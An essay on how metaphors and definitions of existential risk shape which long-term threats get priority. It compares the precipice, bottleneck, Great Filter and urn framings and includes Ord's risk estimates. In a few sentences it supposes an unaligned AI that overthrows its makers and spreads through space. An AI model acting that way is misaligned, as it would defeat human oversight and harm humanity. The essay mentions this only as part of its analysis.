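# Framings of existential risk and how they shape priorities among long-term threats

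## Existential risk, framings and how priorities are set

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential. The event itself is an existential catastrophe. The usual candidates are nuclear war, engineered pandemics, badly designed artificial intelligence and asteroid impacts. No existential catastrophe has ever happened, so nobody can study past cases, and writers rely instead on metaphors and models: a precipice, a bottleneck, a game of Russian roulette, an urn of inventions, a slow accumulation of damage. Each locates the danger differently, so funders who take different ones seriously may support quite different work.

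### What the term covers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term "existential risk" its current meaning. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) sorted risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). A stolen car is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable. Existential risks are both global and terminal, meaning that a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

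Eleven years later, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) redefined an existential risk as one that threatens "premature extinction" or the "permanent and drastic destruction" of humanity's "potential for desirable future development". Adding "premature" means that if humanity flourishes for billions of years and dies out with the stars, it has not suffered an existential catastrophe; Bostrom counts that outcome as a success. Adding "desirable" means that two people can agree on every fact about a future and still disagree about whether it is a catastrophe. Bostrom accepts this and says the concept is partly evaluative.

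An existential catastrophe need not involve extinction, and tyranny is the clearest example. On Bostrom's 2002 grid, a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years would be horrible but endurable, since humanity could eventually recover. But if a world government had surveillance or mind control good enough to put down every revolt for all time, humanity's potential would be gone, even though the species might survive for as long as the Earth stayed habitable. Only one of the four classes of existential catastrophe in his 2013 paper is extinction. In the others, humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity (roughly, the most productivity and control over nature that anyone could feasibly achieve), or reaches it in a badly and irreparably flawed way, or reaches it well and then ruins its prospects. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, likewise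 considers "the extinction of the human species" as a definition and finds at least two problems with it.

A global catastrophic risk threatens serious harm on a global scale, whether or not humanity could recover, so its threshold is lower than that of an existential risk. Baum (2009), in *Review of Global Catastrophic Risks*, reports that Bostrom and his co-editor Milan Ćirković set the threshold roughly at 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage. A pandemic that killed 50 million people would far exceed that threshold, but if the survivors could rebuild, it would not be close to an existential catastrophe.

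Not everyone defines existential risk this way. In *Global Existential Risks*, Pielke quotes a law the United States Congress passed in 2022, which defines it as the potential for an outcome "that would result in human extinction". This definition excludes permanent tyranny. The examples in a Senate bill include pandemics, nuclear war, supervolcanoes and emerging technologies, but not tyranny.

### Parfit's comparison

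The standard argument for giving extinction a category of its own, rather than treating it as the largest disaster on an ordinary scale, comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he asked readers to compare three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see the greater difference between peace and the 99% war, but he believed the difference between 99% and 100% was very much greater.

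Parfit judged the step from 99% of people killed to everyone killed to be worse than the step from peace to 99%, because only the last step removes humanity's future. The first step causes far more deaths. Just under five billion people were alive when he wrote, so going from peace to 99% kills over four and a half billion, and killing the rest adds about fifty million. But the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation is a few thousand years old. If that whole possible history were one day, five thousand years would take up less than half a second.

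Parfit expected agreement both from classical utilitarians, who would point to the lost sum of happiness, and from people who see little value in a mere sum, who would point to the science, art and moral progress that later centuries would have brought. His argument assumes that the survivors of a war that killed 99% of people would rebuild. If they never could, that war would already have caused most of the loss, and Bostrom accordingly lists a collapse without recovery among his existential catastrophes.

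The conclusion can also be rejected on principle. Parfit (2017) examined the view that an outcome cannot be worse if it is worse for no one. This view implies that it would not be worse if there were no people, since people who never exist cannot be deprived of anything. A war that kills everyone is still terrible for those it kills, but the last step is bad only in proportion to its fifty million victims, and extinction no longer belongs in a special category. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, describes a related position on which extinction, other things equal, makes things neither better nor worse, and what matters is to do the best we can for each person who does or ever will exist. The special status of extinction, and much of the priority people give to existential risk, therefore rests on a contested claim about the value of future lives.

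### What a framing is

A framing is a way of describing a problem that emphasises some of its features, causes and remedies and leaves out others. In *Framing*, the communication scholar Robert Entman (1993) defined framing as selecting "some aspects of a perceived reality" and making them more salient to promote a definition of the problem, a diagnosis of its causes, a moral judgement or a remedy. In his example, American reporters during the Cold War presented civil wars abroad as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, atheistic aggression as the moral wrong, and American support for the other side as the remedy.

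Entman's other example is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They told people that a disease would kill 600 and offered two programmes. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. 72% of people chose the certain programme. When Kahneman and Tversky described the same options in terms of deaths, saying that 400 people would die under the certain programme, only 22% chose it.

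Both wordings of the disease problem are equally accurate, since saving 200 of 600 people means that 400 die. Framings of existential risk are rarely equivalent in this way. Calling the present century a precipice, for example, implies that a safer period lies beyond it, which could be false. It is easy to confuse whether a framing is accurate with whether it changes what people prioritise. People may ignore a true framing or spend a great deal of money because of a false one. Entman warned that finding a frame in a text does not show that it influenced readers.

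Framings of existential risk take several forms, the most obvious of which is metaphor. Bostrom likened invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that is easy to make, enormously harmful and impossible to defend against. A reader who accepts this metaphor will look for danger in the next discovery and for safety in global coordination, surveillance and limits on hazardous information. That reader has less reason to think about soil, water or the decay of institutions.

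Definitions also shape priorities by determining which events count as existential risks. Bostrom's definition excludes the two world wars and AIDS, and in 2002 he called such events "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life" when seen from the standpoint of humankind as a whole. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, attacks this exclusion because it puts genocide in a lesser class by stipulation.

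A comparison can frame a problem by what it leaves out. Cold War debates about nuclear deterrence often focused on whether it was better to be "red or dead". McMahan (1986) replied that this was too narrow a basis for the argument because it ignored people in other countries and, perhaps most importantly, the effects of a nuclear war on future generations.

Formal models also depend on choices about what to include, though they look more neutral than any of these. For example, a model might use a single number r, the probability of an existential catastrophe in one century given survival to its start. The chance of surviving n centuries is then (1 − r)^n. This model is clear and useful, but it has no variable for lesser harms that make a later catastrophe more likely.

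### Four things every framing fixes

Whoever frames existential risk, in whatever form, takes a position on four matters, often without saying so.

Framings of existential risk differ on whether the loss that matters is deaths, extinction, or the loss of potential, and the last requires a theory of what the potential was for. Bostrom imagines a future of great wealth run by machines that lack consciousness. It would be a great success by most economic measures, but he counts it as a catastrophe because arguably nobody would be there to enjoy it.

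Framings also differ in how they expect risk to change over time. In 2002 Bostrom argued that, apart from rare asteroid or comet impacts, there were probably no significant existential risks before the middle of the twentieth century. In 2013 he argued that risk might become very low after technological maturity because self-sustaining space colonies would survive a disaster on any one planet, fewer dangerous technologies would remain undiscovered, and superintelligent advisers would help people foresee trouble. Together, these claims describe the present as a peak in risk, a hypothesis called the time of perils. Someone who expects risk to stay level or keep rising has to think differently about what surviving this century would achieve.

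There is much less discussion of what should count as a single cause. Bostrom's 2002 list of sudden extinctions treats each hazard separately and leaves out biodiversity loss, air pollution and a gradual loss of fertility as too unlikely to bring about a global terminal disaster. That may well be right for each of them alone, but such a list doesn't cover several of them striking a weakened society together. Bostrom did recognise one such interaction, in which people use up the easily reached coal, oil and minerals, and the survivors of some other cataclysm may then be unable to rebuild. He nevertheless judged scenarios in which humanity survives but never realises its potential to be, as a group, much less probable than sudden extinction, and advised against giving them a dominant role.

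Finally, a framing determines what the risk is compared with. Bostrom plots world population over the past century and notes that the world wars, the Spanish flu and the Holocaust barely register on the curve. They would look immense next to any other disaster of the century. The curve serves his argument that existential catastrophes are bad because they destroy the future, but a reader could also conclude from it that anything short of extinction hardly matters.

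### From a framing to a ranking

Setting priorities means deciding how to divide money, work and attention among threats. The basic tool is expected value, calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Risk analysts similarly define risk, in Baum's summary, as probability times magnitude.

In his best-known calculation, Bostrom assumes that one billion people can live on Earth at any time for a billion years. If each life lasts about a century, that makes 10^16 lives. Lowering the probability of an existential catastrophe by one millionth of one percentage point (10^-8) would then produce an expected gain of 10^8 lives, a hundred times the value of saving a million people. From calculations like this, Bostrom drew a rule of thumb called Maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe.

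The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends on premises that Bostrom states openly: lives usually have positive value, their values add up, and it makes no difference when a life takes place or whether the person already exists. He also lists reasons for prevention that don't need these premises, including loyalty to the human future as a shared project and a duty to pass on what earlier generations left. Those reasons support caring about existential risk but don't produce a figure like 10^16, and Bostrom concedes that the priority of the cause may vary substantially from one moral theory to another.

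The probabilities are also unreliable. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of some disaster at one in a billion, but there is one chance in a thousand that the analysis is seriously flawed, and one chance in a thousand of the disaster if it is. The overall probability is then about one in a million, a thousand times the analyst's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error. These numbers are invented, but Bostrom makes the general point. He also says that the usual estimates of total existential risk this century, 10 to 20%, depend heavily on subjective judgement.

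Expected value does not yet tell anyone where the next dollar should go. For that, effective altruists, who try to direct money and careers to wherever they do the most good, commonly ask about scale (how much good it would do to solve the problem), tractability (how much of it extra effort would solve) and neglectedness (how little effort it gets already). Written as a product:

good per extra dollar = (good per 1% of the problem solved) × (% solved per 1% more resources) × (% more resources per extra dollar)

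The last factor is large when few people are working on the problem, because each extra dollar then increases total resources by a larger percentage. Bostrom raised similar considerations in 2002, when he wrote that a risk is more serious if our actions can change its probability and noted how little systematic work existed.

Measuring neglectedness requires deciding which research to count. *Endgame Philosophy* recalls that in 2013 Bostrom found 900 papers on dung beetles in the Scopus database and fewer than 50 on "human extinction". A repeat search for the chapter in March 2020 found 2,103 on dung beetles, 100 on "human extinction" and 7,166 on genocide. Whether the field looks neglected depends partly on whether it includes genocide research, which in turn depends on how existential risk is defined.

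A small example, again with invented numbers, isolates the effect of defining the loss.

| | Threat A | Threat B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of happening this century | 20% | 0.1% |
| Deaths if it happens | 200 million | 8 billion (everyone) |
| Chance that it ends in extinction, if it happens | 1 in 100,000 | certain |
| Expected deaths this century | about 40 million | 8 million |
| Chance of extinction this century | 0.0002% | 0.1% |

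Threat A ranks first by five to one if the loss is measured in deaths this century, but B ranks first by five hundred to one if the loss is extinction. The two rankings differ only in how they define the loss. Other factors could still reverse either one. B would lead on deaths if it were a little over five times as tractable as A, whereas A would have to be over five hundred times as tractable as B to lead on extinction. A hypothetical Threat C, a 0.5% chance of a permanent global tyranny that kills nobody, would score zero on both measures but rank first if the loss were defined as the destruction of humanity's potential.

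### Which evidence answers which question

Arguments and models can help test whether a framing is sound. Analyzing a metaphor reveals its assumptions. A formal model can show what follows from those assumptions, which sometimes surprises people who hold them, but it cannot show that they are true. Causal analysis examines whether catastrophes would happen the way a framing implies. Critical reading can identify whose losses the framing leaves out and who would gain authority if everyone accepted it.

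None of that shows whether a framing influences anyone. Surveys can show that people give different probabilities when a question is worded differently. Controlled experiments provide better evidence of cause because researchers assign the wording at random, but they usually measure readers' answers a few minutes later, not effects on government budgets. Records of research, funding and policy show what institutions did, but it is hard to separate the effect of the framing from other influences.

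Parfit's comparison needs both argument and psychological evidence. His claim that the last 1% of deaths is the greater loss is a matter for argument. He also asserted, without data, that most people think otherwise. Warren (2019), in *We're not great at thinking about the long-term consequences of catastrophes*, reported on researchers who had since tested this psychological claim.

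## Precipice, bottleneck, filter and urn: what the metaphors claim

### The precipice

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, called his 2020 book on existential risk *The Precipice*, also his name for the present age. He pictures humanity on a long walk through wilderness, coming over a high pass to find that the only way on is a narrow, crumbling path along a cliff. The path starts in 1945 with the first atomic bomb, when in Ord's view the dangers people pose to themselves overtook those from nature.

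Ord told the interviewer Andy Fitch that by "precipice" he meant a ledge that humanity has to walk along, not a cliff "that one can and should pull back from". A reader could still take the title as advice to stop or turn back. Ord doesn't claim that dangerous technologies are bad on balance, and he thinks a more mature humanity would put as much talent into governing them as it now puts into developing them.

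The picture combines two claims, that danger is now far above its historical level and that the path ends somewhere safe. The low historical level is the best-supported part. Humans have survived natural hazards for about 2,000 centuries. If those hazards had carried a risk of one in a hundred per century, the odds of surviving this long would have been about one in 500 million. At a risk of one in 2,000 per century, the odds would have been better than one in three. A known weakness of this argument is that only survivors can make it, so a species that had merely been lucky would find its own record just as reassuring. The fossil record of other species is less open to that objection. A typical species lasts about a million years, or 10,000 centuries, which fits Ord's figure of about 1 in 10,000 per century for all natural hazards together.

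No such record exists for the dangers people create, and Ord's estimates for these are his own judgement after years of reading and talking to specialists.

| Source of existential catastrophe | Ord's estimate for the next 100 years (2020) |
|---|---|
| Unaligned artificial intelligence (AI whose goals conflict with human ones) | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
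| Other human-made risks, such as permanent dystopia | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| All natural hazards | about 1 in 10,000 |
| Total | 1 in 6 |

Ord compares his one-in-six estimate to a single round of Russian roulette. He calls this level of risk unsustainable. At one in six per century, humanity would have slightly less than an even chance of lasting four centuries. He also warns that each of his estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. That range may be too narrow. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews pointed out that, with so little hard evidence, a more sceptical reasoner could arrive at a total of one in 1,000.

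Ord's list puts AI a hundred times above nuclear war, but he also told Fitch that ruling out war between great powers this century would remove perhaps a tenth of all existential risk. A tenth of one in six is one in 60, some seventeen times his figure for nuclear war. The figure is so much higher because he counts great-power war as a risk factor, something that makes other catastrophes more likely, for instance by pushing rivals to build weapons they would otherwise leave alone. He thinks climate change, too, matters more as a risk factor than as a direct threat. Funders using Ord's numbers will therefore put nuclear work near the bottom if they rank the hazards one by one, but may put peace between great powers near the top if they ask what makes the whole list worse.

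#### What lies past the ledge

Ord calls the far end of the path existential security, a state in which existential risk is low, though not necessarily zero, and stays low. *What is existential security* describes two ways to get there. The yearly risk can keep trending downwards, or it can settle at an extremely low level. Even a tiny constant risk makes catastrophe practically certain given enough time, so the second way can only give humanity a long future. If the risk instead began at one in six and halved every century, humanity would have about a 70% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe.

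The precipice metaphor is most likely to mislead by suggesting that humanity will reach safety if it keeps going. A mountain path already has a far end for the traveller to reach, but on Ord's account people have to build existential security out of norms, treaties and institutions, and surviving two or three dangerous centuries does not guarantee that they will. The metaphor also presents failure as a single, complete fall, which makes slow or partial damage hard to see.

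Ord would leave most ethical argument until humanity has reached existential security. Humanity would then enter what he calls the Long Reflection and work out what sort of future is best before building it. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that some of the ethics cannot wait, because the choice of which risks to reduce depends on it. For example, if creating happy people is not good in itself but creating miserable people is bad, a peaceful extinction might be no loss, while a permanent dystopia would be dreadful. Someone who holds this view should prioritize threats where dystopia makes up a large share of the risk, and the reviewer thinks AI is such a threat. Ord replies that people unsure of their ethics should keep their options open, since a surviving humanity can still change its mind. The reviewer answers that survival can also close options, because humanity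 might get stuck in a terrible state.

#### How Ord revised the picture

In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord reassessed four of the risks. He judged that climate risk had fallen, nuclear risk had risen, and pandemic and AI risk had changed a great deal with no clear overall direction. He gave no new probabilities, saying that the old ones were mostly rounded to the nearest factor of ten and that none had changed by that much.

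Climate risk fell for two reasons. Emissions were no longer heading for the worst of the standard scenarios, partly because people had acted. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had also narrowed its likely range for the warming that follows a doubling of carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. The earlier range had hardly changed in forty years, and much of the existential risk had come from the chance that the true value lay above it. In the precipice metaphor, people had stepped back from the edge and had also found that the ledge was wider than it looked. Only the first is to anyone's credit, but both are reasons to spend additional money on other risks.

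The nuclear danger, by contrast, had grown. Russia had invaded Ukraine, and the last major arms treaty between Russia and the United States was due to lapse in 2026. Work on nuclear risk had also shrunk, as the MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45% of its private funding, had left the field. On pandemics, Ord weighed the failures of public institutions during Covid against the arrival of vaccines within a year, when the previous record was ten years. On AI, he took some comfort that language models learn a great deal about human values from text and are not agents by nature, though he added that people would probably turn them into agents, as companies since have. He was more worried by the race between the largest technology companies.

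In a speech that the Australian Treasury (2026) published in May, a minister defined extinction as "the complete loss of our species" and gave Ord's one in six as the odds. Ord's figure also covers collapses without recovery and permanent dystopias, so it cannot be his estimate for extinction alone.

### Perils, adolescence and the hinge of history

The idea of a dangerous passage is older than Ord's book. The phrase "time of perils" comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan's *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), which imagines a history that may have played out on many worlds. Life appears, and intelligent creatures evolve and discover science, which gives them the power to save and take lives on an unprecedented scale. Some civilisations limit what anyone may do and "safely pass through the time of perils". Others are less lucky or less prudent, and die out.

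Sagan attributes the danger to a mismatch between power and wisdom, and Ord agrees. *Ord on the precipice that faces us* reproduces a passage from his book in which he writes that humanity's wisdom "has grown only falteringly, if at all", and that risk keeps increasing as the gap widens. If they are right, particular weapons and pathogens are symptoms of the mismatch, and removing one only makes room for the next. Work on foresight, international institutions and restraint then becomes a higher priority. But nobody has a good measure of collective wisdom, so the claim that it lags behind power is hard to test. A doubter could point out that governments on both sides of the Cold War worked together to eradicate smallpox.

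The adolescence metaphor is the same idea with a person in place of a civilisation. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, used it for the title of a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. The essay opens with a scene from the film of Sagan's novel *Contact*, in which an astronomer says she would ask an alien civilisation how it survived its technological adolescence without destroying itself. For Amodei, powerful AI is the test. The metaphor has a hopeful bias that a precipice lacks, because nearly all teenagers grow up. They do so on a biological schedule and usually have adults around who have been through it, while humanity has neither. Adolescence is also unavoidable, so a reader who accepts the metaphor may assume without argument that the new powers have to arrive and that the only question is how to behave once they do.

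In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit wrote that we live during "the hinge of history". He argued that the world has never changed so fast and that people will soon be able to transform themselves as well as their surroundings. If they act wisely over the next few centuries, he thought, humanity will survive its "most dangerous and decisive period", and our descendants could then spread through the galaxy.

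"Decisive" is the new part, and it doesn't always go with "dangerous". If an undetectable burst of radiation were about to sterilise the Earth, the people alive would be in great danger but could do nothing about it. By contrast, the drafters of a constitution for a permanent world government might be perfectly safe and have more influence than anyone before or since.

In *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?* (2020), the philosopher William MacAskill defines a time's influence, roughly, as how much good a person can expect to do by spending a given amount of resources directly at that time rather than investing them for later. He gives two arguments for doubting that ours is among the most influential times. The first starts from base rates. If humanity lasts a million years, or 10,000 centuries, a century picked at random has one chance in 10,000 of being the most influential. Raising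 the chance for our century to 50% would take evidence about 10,000 times likelier if ours is the most influential than if it is not. The longer humanity lasts, the stronger that evidence would have to be. The second argument is inductive. People's ability to affect the long run has grown along with their knowledge, so later generations should be able to affect it even more.

Andreas Mogensen, another Oxford philosopher, replied in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis* (2022), which found important ambiguities in MacAskill's definition of influence and criticised both arguments. Some of the problems are easy to see. The base-rate argument treats our century as if it were drawn at random from all past and future centuries, but we know that it comes early, when humanity lives on one planet and can still affect most of its future. The inductive argument relies on a past rise in influence, which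 doesn't show that the peak is still to come, because every peak follows a rise.

Whether this is the hinge of history affects how a good deal of money should be used. If later generations will be able to do more with it, the best course now may be to invest, do research and pass resources on, but if this is the hinge, saving is a mistake. Believing in a time of perils does not settle whether to spend now, since the risk could be high and still be very expensive to reduce. Someone who rejects the hinge can still think that a cheap way of preventing a pandemic is well worth funding.

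### The bottleneck

In population biology, a bottleneck is a sharp fall in a population's numbers that removes much of its genetic variation. The loss depends on how small the population becomes and how long it stays small. An idealised population of N breeding animals loses a fraction 1/(2N) of its remaining variation to chance in each generation. That is 0.05% for a thousand animals and 5% for ten. After ten generations at ten animals, about 60% of the original variation is left.

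The northern elephant seal shows what happens after a population bottleneck. Hunters had reduced it to perhaps a few dozen animals by the end of the nineteenth century. It has since recovered to well over 100,000, but the seals are still genetically very similar because they all descend from the same few survivors. Although numbers can recover within a century, new mutations take far longer to restore genetic variety.

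The biologist E. O. Wilson applied the bottleneck metaphor to all life in *The Future of Life* (2002). He expected human numbers and consumption to press hardest on nature during the twenty-first century, after which population would level off and start to decline. He argued that the task was to bring as many other species as possible through this period. The sociologist William Catton applied the metaphor to humanity. In *Bottleneck* (2009), he argued that people had so far exceeded what the planet could support that their numbers would probably fall drastically this century.

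Both uses allow humanity to get through with losses, whereas on a precipice it either falls or arrives intact. Only some pass through a bottleneck, and they shape everything that comes later. For example, a single harsh dictatorship might recover first from a nuclear war and repopulate the world. Humanity would have survived, and might eventually be rich, but its later institutions would descend from a very small sample of those that existed before the war. That could be a trajectory change, a lasting shift in how good the future is without any existential catastrophe, but if the dictatorship proved permanent, the outcome would be worse than a trajectory change.

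For someone thinking about a bottleneck, the practical question is what has to get through. Seed banks, archives, small languages, legal traditions and wild habitats all look more important, because each is hard to recreate once lost. Species loss, which is missing from Bostrom's list of sudden extinctions, gains the most importance because Wilson sees it as the main thing at stake.

Like a mountain path, a bottleneck has a far side, so the metaphor implies that the danger will end. Wilson had reason to expect this, since birth rates were already falling. There is no comparable reason to expect that pressure from new weapons will ease by itself. The metaphor can also make a terrible event sound like a stage of development. Only survivors could say "Humanity came through the bottleneck", and it would be true even if nine in ten people had died.

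### The Great Filter

In *The Great Filter*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) treated the apparent lifelessness of space as possible evidence of danger. Life on Earth has spread into every niche it could reach, and Hanson expected at least some descendants of any advanced species to spread in the same way to planets, then stars, then galaxies, changing them in ways astronomers would notice. Nobody has seen a sign of this among the billion trillion stars in view.

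So something must stop dead matter from turning into a civilisation that expands across space. Hanson set out a rough path: a suitable star system, a molecule that reproduces, simple cells, complex cells, sexual reproduction, many-celled life, tool-using animals with big brains, humanity's present position, and then rapid colonisation of space. At least one step has to be far harder than it looks. Humanity may go on to expand if the hard step is already behind it, but if that step lies ahead, something stops almost every species that gets this far.

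Each discovery that an early step was easy means that more of the filter lies ahead, which is why Hanson expected evidence of extraterrestrial life to be valuable but unwelcome. In an earlier online message, Hanson (1996) wrote that if the filter lies ahead, humanity's chance of starting a lasting expansion is about 1 in 10^20, and people should become "obsessively focused on finding and avoiding disaster scenarios".

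Hanson uses a puzzle about locks to explore whether the history of life can show which steps were hard. A burglar has one hour to open five locks by trial and error, and they would normally take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. He will almost always fail. When he does succeed, the two easy locks take about as long as usual, but each of the three hard ones takes between 0.20 and 0.24 hours on average. The 100-hour lock takes no longer than the 10-hour one because only very lucky burglars appear in the sample. Applied to evolution, this means that the time a hard step took doesn't show how improbable it was, but that hard steps should be spread fairly evenly. Hanson found about five roughly equal gaps between major changes in the fossil record, with several caveats about changes in the environment. This is some evidence that hard steps lie in our past, which is modestly reassuring about our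 future.

The filter metaphor directs attention to threats that would leave no survivors able to start again and would strike almost any technological species, whatever its politics. Centauri Dreams' *The ‘Great Filter’ Tackles Fermi* (2008) recounts Bostrom's example of a disaster that falls short of this. The Goths took Rome in 410, but Europe eventually rebuilt, and a delay of a thousand years is trivial for a civilisation that might last millions. Hanson urged taking nuclear war and ecological collapse especially seriously. He proposed protecting ecosystems even if this substantially slowed growth, being cautious about physics experiments that might destroy the world, and building refuges like Biosphere 2, a sealed artificial habitat in Arizona.

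Hostile AI does surprisingly badly on this test. *Superintelligence 27*, a set of notes for a reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, records Kenzi Amodei's argument that an AI which overthrew its makers and spread through space would be as visible as its makers. Nobody has seen such an AI, so it probably doesn't explain why we see no other civilisations, and people who take the filter seriously should worry more about dangers that come before such AI, including ones nobody has thought of. A commenter on the notes replied that an AI could destroy a civilisation and then not spread into space. That seems right, and it limits the argument to AIs that expand. People who accept this argument would rank the same threats in nearly the opposite order from people who accept Ord's estimates.

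There are two larger difficulties. The first comes from Carl Shulman, who writes on existential risk. He pointed out that if nearly every civilisation fails, most of them probably tried the obvious precautions, so the fact that a precaution occurs to us is evidence that it doesn't work. A filter ahead of us therefore makes action more urgent but lowers confidence in any particular action. The second is that an empty sky may be little evidence of what lies ahead. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Ord, found that given how uncertain the early steps are, there is a substantial chance that no other intelligent life exists in the observable universe, so an empty sky would be no surprise.

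The word "filter" suggests one great barrier, but Hanson's argument requires only that the steps be hard to pass in combination. If each of nine steps stopped all but one candidate in 200, about one in 500 billion billion would pass them all.

### The urn of inventions

In Bostrom's urn metaphor, danger comes from discovery, and each invention is a ball drawn from the urn. Bostrom thinks most of the balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, with some in shades of grey, and that their cumulative effect has been overwhelmingly positive. A black ball would destroy the civilisation that drew it. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which sets out the metaphor, notes that inventions have destroyed other people's civilisations, as European ships and weapons did in the Americas. No invention has yet destroyed humanity as a whole.

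Bostrom and van der Merwe, in *How vulnerable is the world?*, argue that civilization has survived its inventions so far through luck. When the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, nobody knew how hard a bomb would be to make. It turned out to need several kilos of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. If it had needed only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery, secrecy would have failed, because others would have made the same discovery. Governments could have tried to confiscate all glass and batteries, but some would still have reached the small fraction of people who would use such a weapon out of hatred, delusion or greed. Halving the number of such people would not have halved the risk, since any one of them could have done the damage.

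Easy mass destruction is only one kind of black ball. Another is a technology that makes a surprise attack safe for the attacker, so that two states each strike for fear that the other will. With the remaining kind, ordinary behaviour causes the destruction, without malice or a crisis. If the climate had been so sensitive that ordinary emissions produced 20°C of warming, hundreds of millions of drivers and electricity users would have wrecked civilisation through their small individual contributions.

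The remedies follow from the picture. People could stop drawing balls, which Bostrom and van der Merwe consider unrealistic and so harmful that it would itself be a catastrophe. They could try to change human motives everywhere, which looks very hard. That leaves policing good enough to stop any individual, and global governance strong enough to make every state cooperate. At the extreme, everyone would wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, and officers would watch for suspicious behaviour. Bostrom and van der Merwe acknowledge that such a system could protect despots from rebellion, and they do not say whether it would be worth it. In the nearer term they suggest narrower measures, such as giving the Biological Weapons Convention verification powers and limiting DNA synthesis machines to a few closely monitored providers.

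Unlike a ledge, an urn has no far side to reach. Surviving a hundred draws does not make the next one safer, and the risk continues for as long as invention does. It might end if the urn ran out, though nobody knows how many draws that would take. Bostrom's own 2013 argument, that a technologically mature civilisation would have few dangerous discoveries left to make, implies that the urn could run out.

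The urn metaphor's weak point is its assumption that each draw leaves the remaining balls unchanged. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* objects that if the colours are independent and random, no technology can reduce later risks, which contradicts Bostrom's own view that better policing and governance could make the world safe. Ord gives several examples of inventions that would make later draws less dangerous: sequencing that can detect an unknown pathogen in waste water, ultraviolet light that kills germs in shared air, and faster vaccines. People also choose which technologies to pursue. A funder who could tell protective research from dangerous research would want the protective work to come first, rather than to slow everything down. The basic urn metaphor gives her no way to think about that order.

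Bostrom set a low bar for "civilisational devastation", which he defines as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a fall of more than half in global output lasting more than a decade. With eight billion people alive, 15% is 1.2 billion. Humanity could recover from that, so a black ball need not cause an existential catastrophe. Trying to prevent the devastation might cause one, because a surveillance state strong enough to stop every lone bomber could also be strong enough to make a tyranny permanent.

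### State risk and transition risk

The metaphors imply different answers about whether to hurry. Bostrom seems to have originated a distinction that helps here, between state risks and transition risks, also called step risks. A state risk comes from being in a certain condition and builds up over time. A transition risk comes from passing from one condition to another. *EA Forum's State vs. step risk* gives asteroids as the standard example of a state risk, because unless someone can deflect them, a collision by 2030 is more likely than one by 2029. AI is perhaps the clearest transition risk, since the danger comes with the arrival of the new systems and does not generally depend on how many years that takes.

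State risk is a reason to hurry, because every year spent in the dangerous condition adds to the total risk. Transition risk is a reason to take care, which does not always mean delaying. Waiting helps only if people use the time to prepare, and it can hurt if the most careful developers wait while reckless ones carry on.

When both kinds of risk are present, they have to be traded against each other. Suppose, for illustration, that a new technology would end a background risk of catastrophe of 0.1% a year, but has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe when it arrives. Ten years of delay adds about one percentage point of background risk, so the delay is worth it only if preparation brings the arrival risk down from 10% to below about 9.1%. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a big part of Bostrom's case against faster computer hardware is that he thinks the state risk of life before advanced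 AI is low compared with the risk of the transition. Kenzi Amodei disputes that premise with an argument from the Great Filter. If something kills nearly every civilisation before it develops AI, remaining at that stage is the more dangerous choice.

*EA Forum* argues that most existential risk comes from transitions, because human-made dangers are much larger than natural ones and tend to be transition risks. The claim that human-made dangers tend to be transition risks is doubtful. The danger of nuclear war lasts as long as the arsenals do, and engineered pandemics will probably remain possible once the techniques have spread. The conclusion may still hold on Ord's figures, but mainly because AI makes up more than half of his total.

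Ord's ledge contains both kinds of risk, since the path is crumbling and a careless step is fatal, so the image supports hurrying about as well as it supports going slowly. The urn fits neither category neatly. Its risk grows with the number of draws, not the number of years, so slower research spreads out the danger without reducing it, unless people use the extra time to work on governance or protective technology.

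The table compares the metaphors on the four matters that every framing fixes, and adds the threats that each one moves up the list.

| Metaphor | The loss | Risk over time | The cause | The comparison | Threats it favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precipice | Humanity's potential | High since 1945, low again if people build existential security | Separate hazards, mostly technological, made worse by risk factors | The natural background; Russian roulette | AI, engineered pandemics |
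| Time of perils, adolescence | A civilisation and its future | High until wisdom catches up with power | Power growing faster than wisdom | Other civilisations; a person growing up | Powerful new technologies in general |
| Hinge of history | The chance to shape everything later | Influence peaks now, and danger may peak with it | Choices that later generations cannot undo | All other periods | Lock-in, extinction |
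| Bottleneck | Variety, and whatever fails to get through | Pressure rises, peaks and eases | Demand outrunning what nature can supply | The population before and after | Species loss, resource depletion, climate change |
| Great Filter | A future of expansion into space | High only if the hard step lies ahead | Anything that stops nearly every civilisation | A silent sky | Nuclear war, ecological collapse, unknown dangers before AI |
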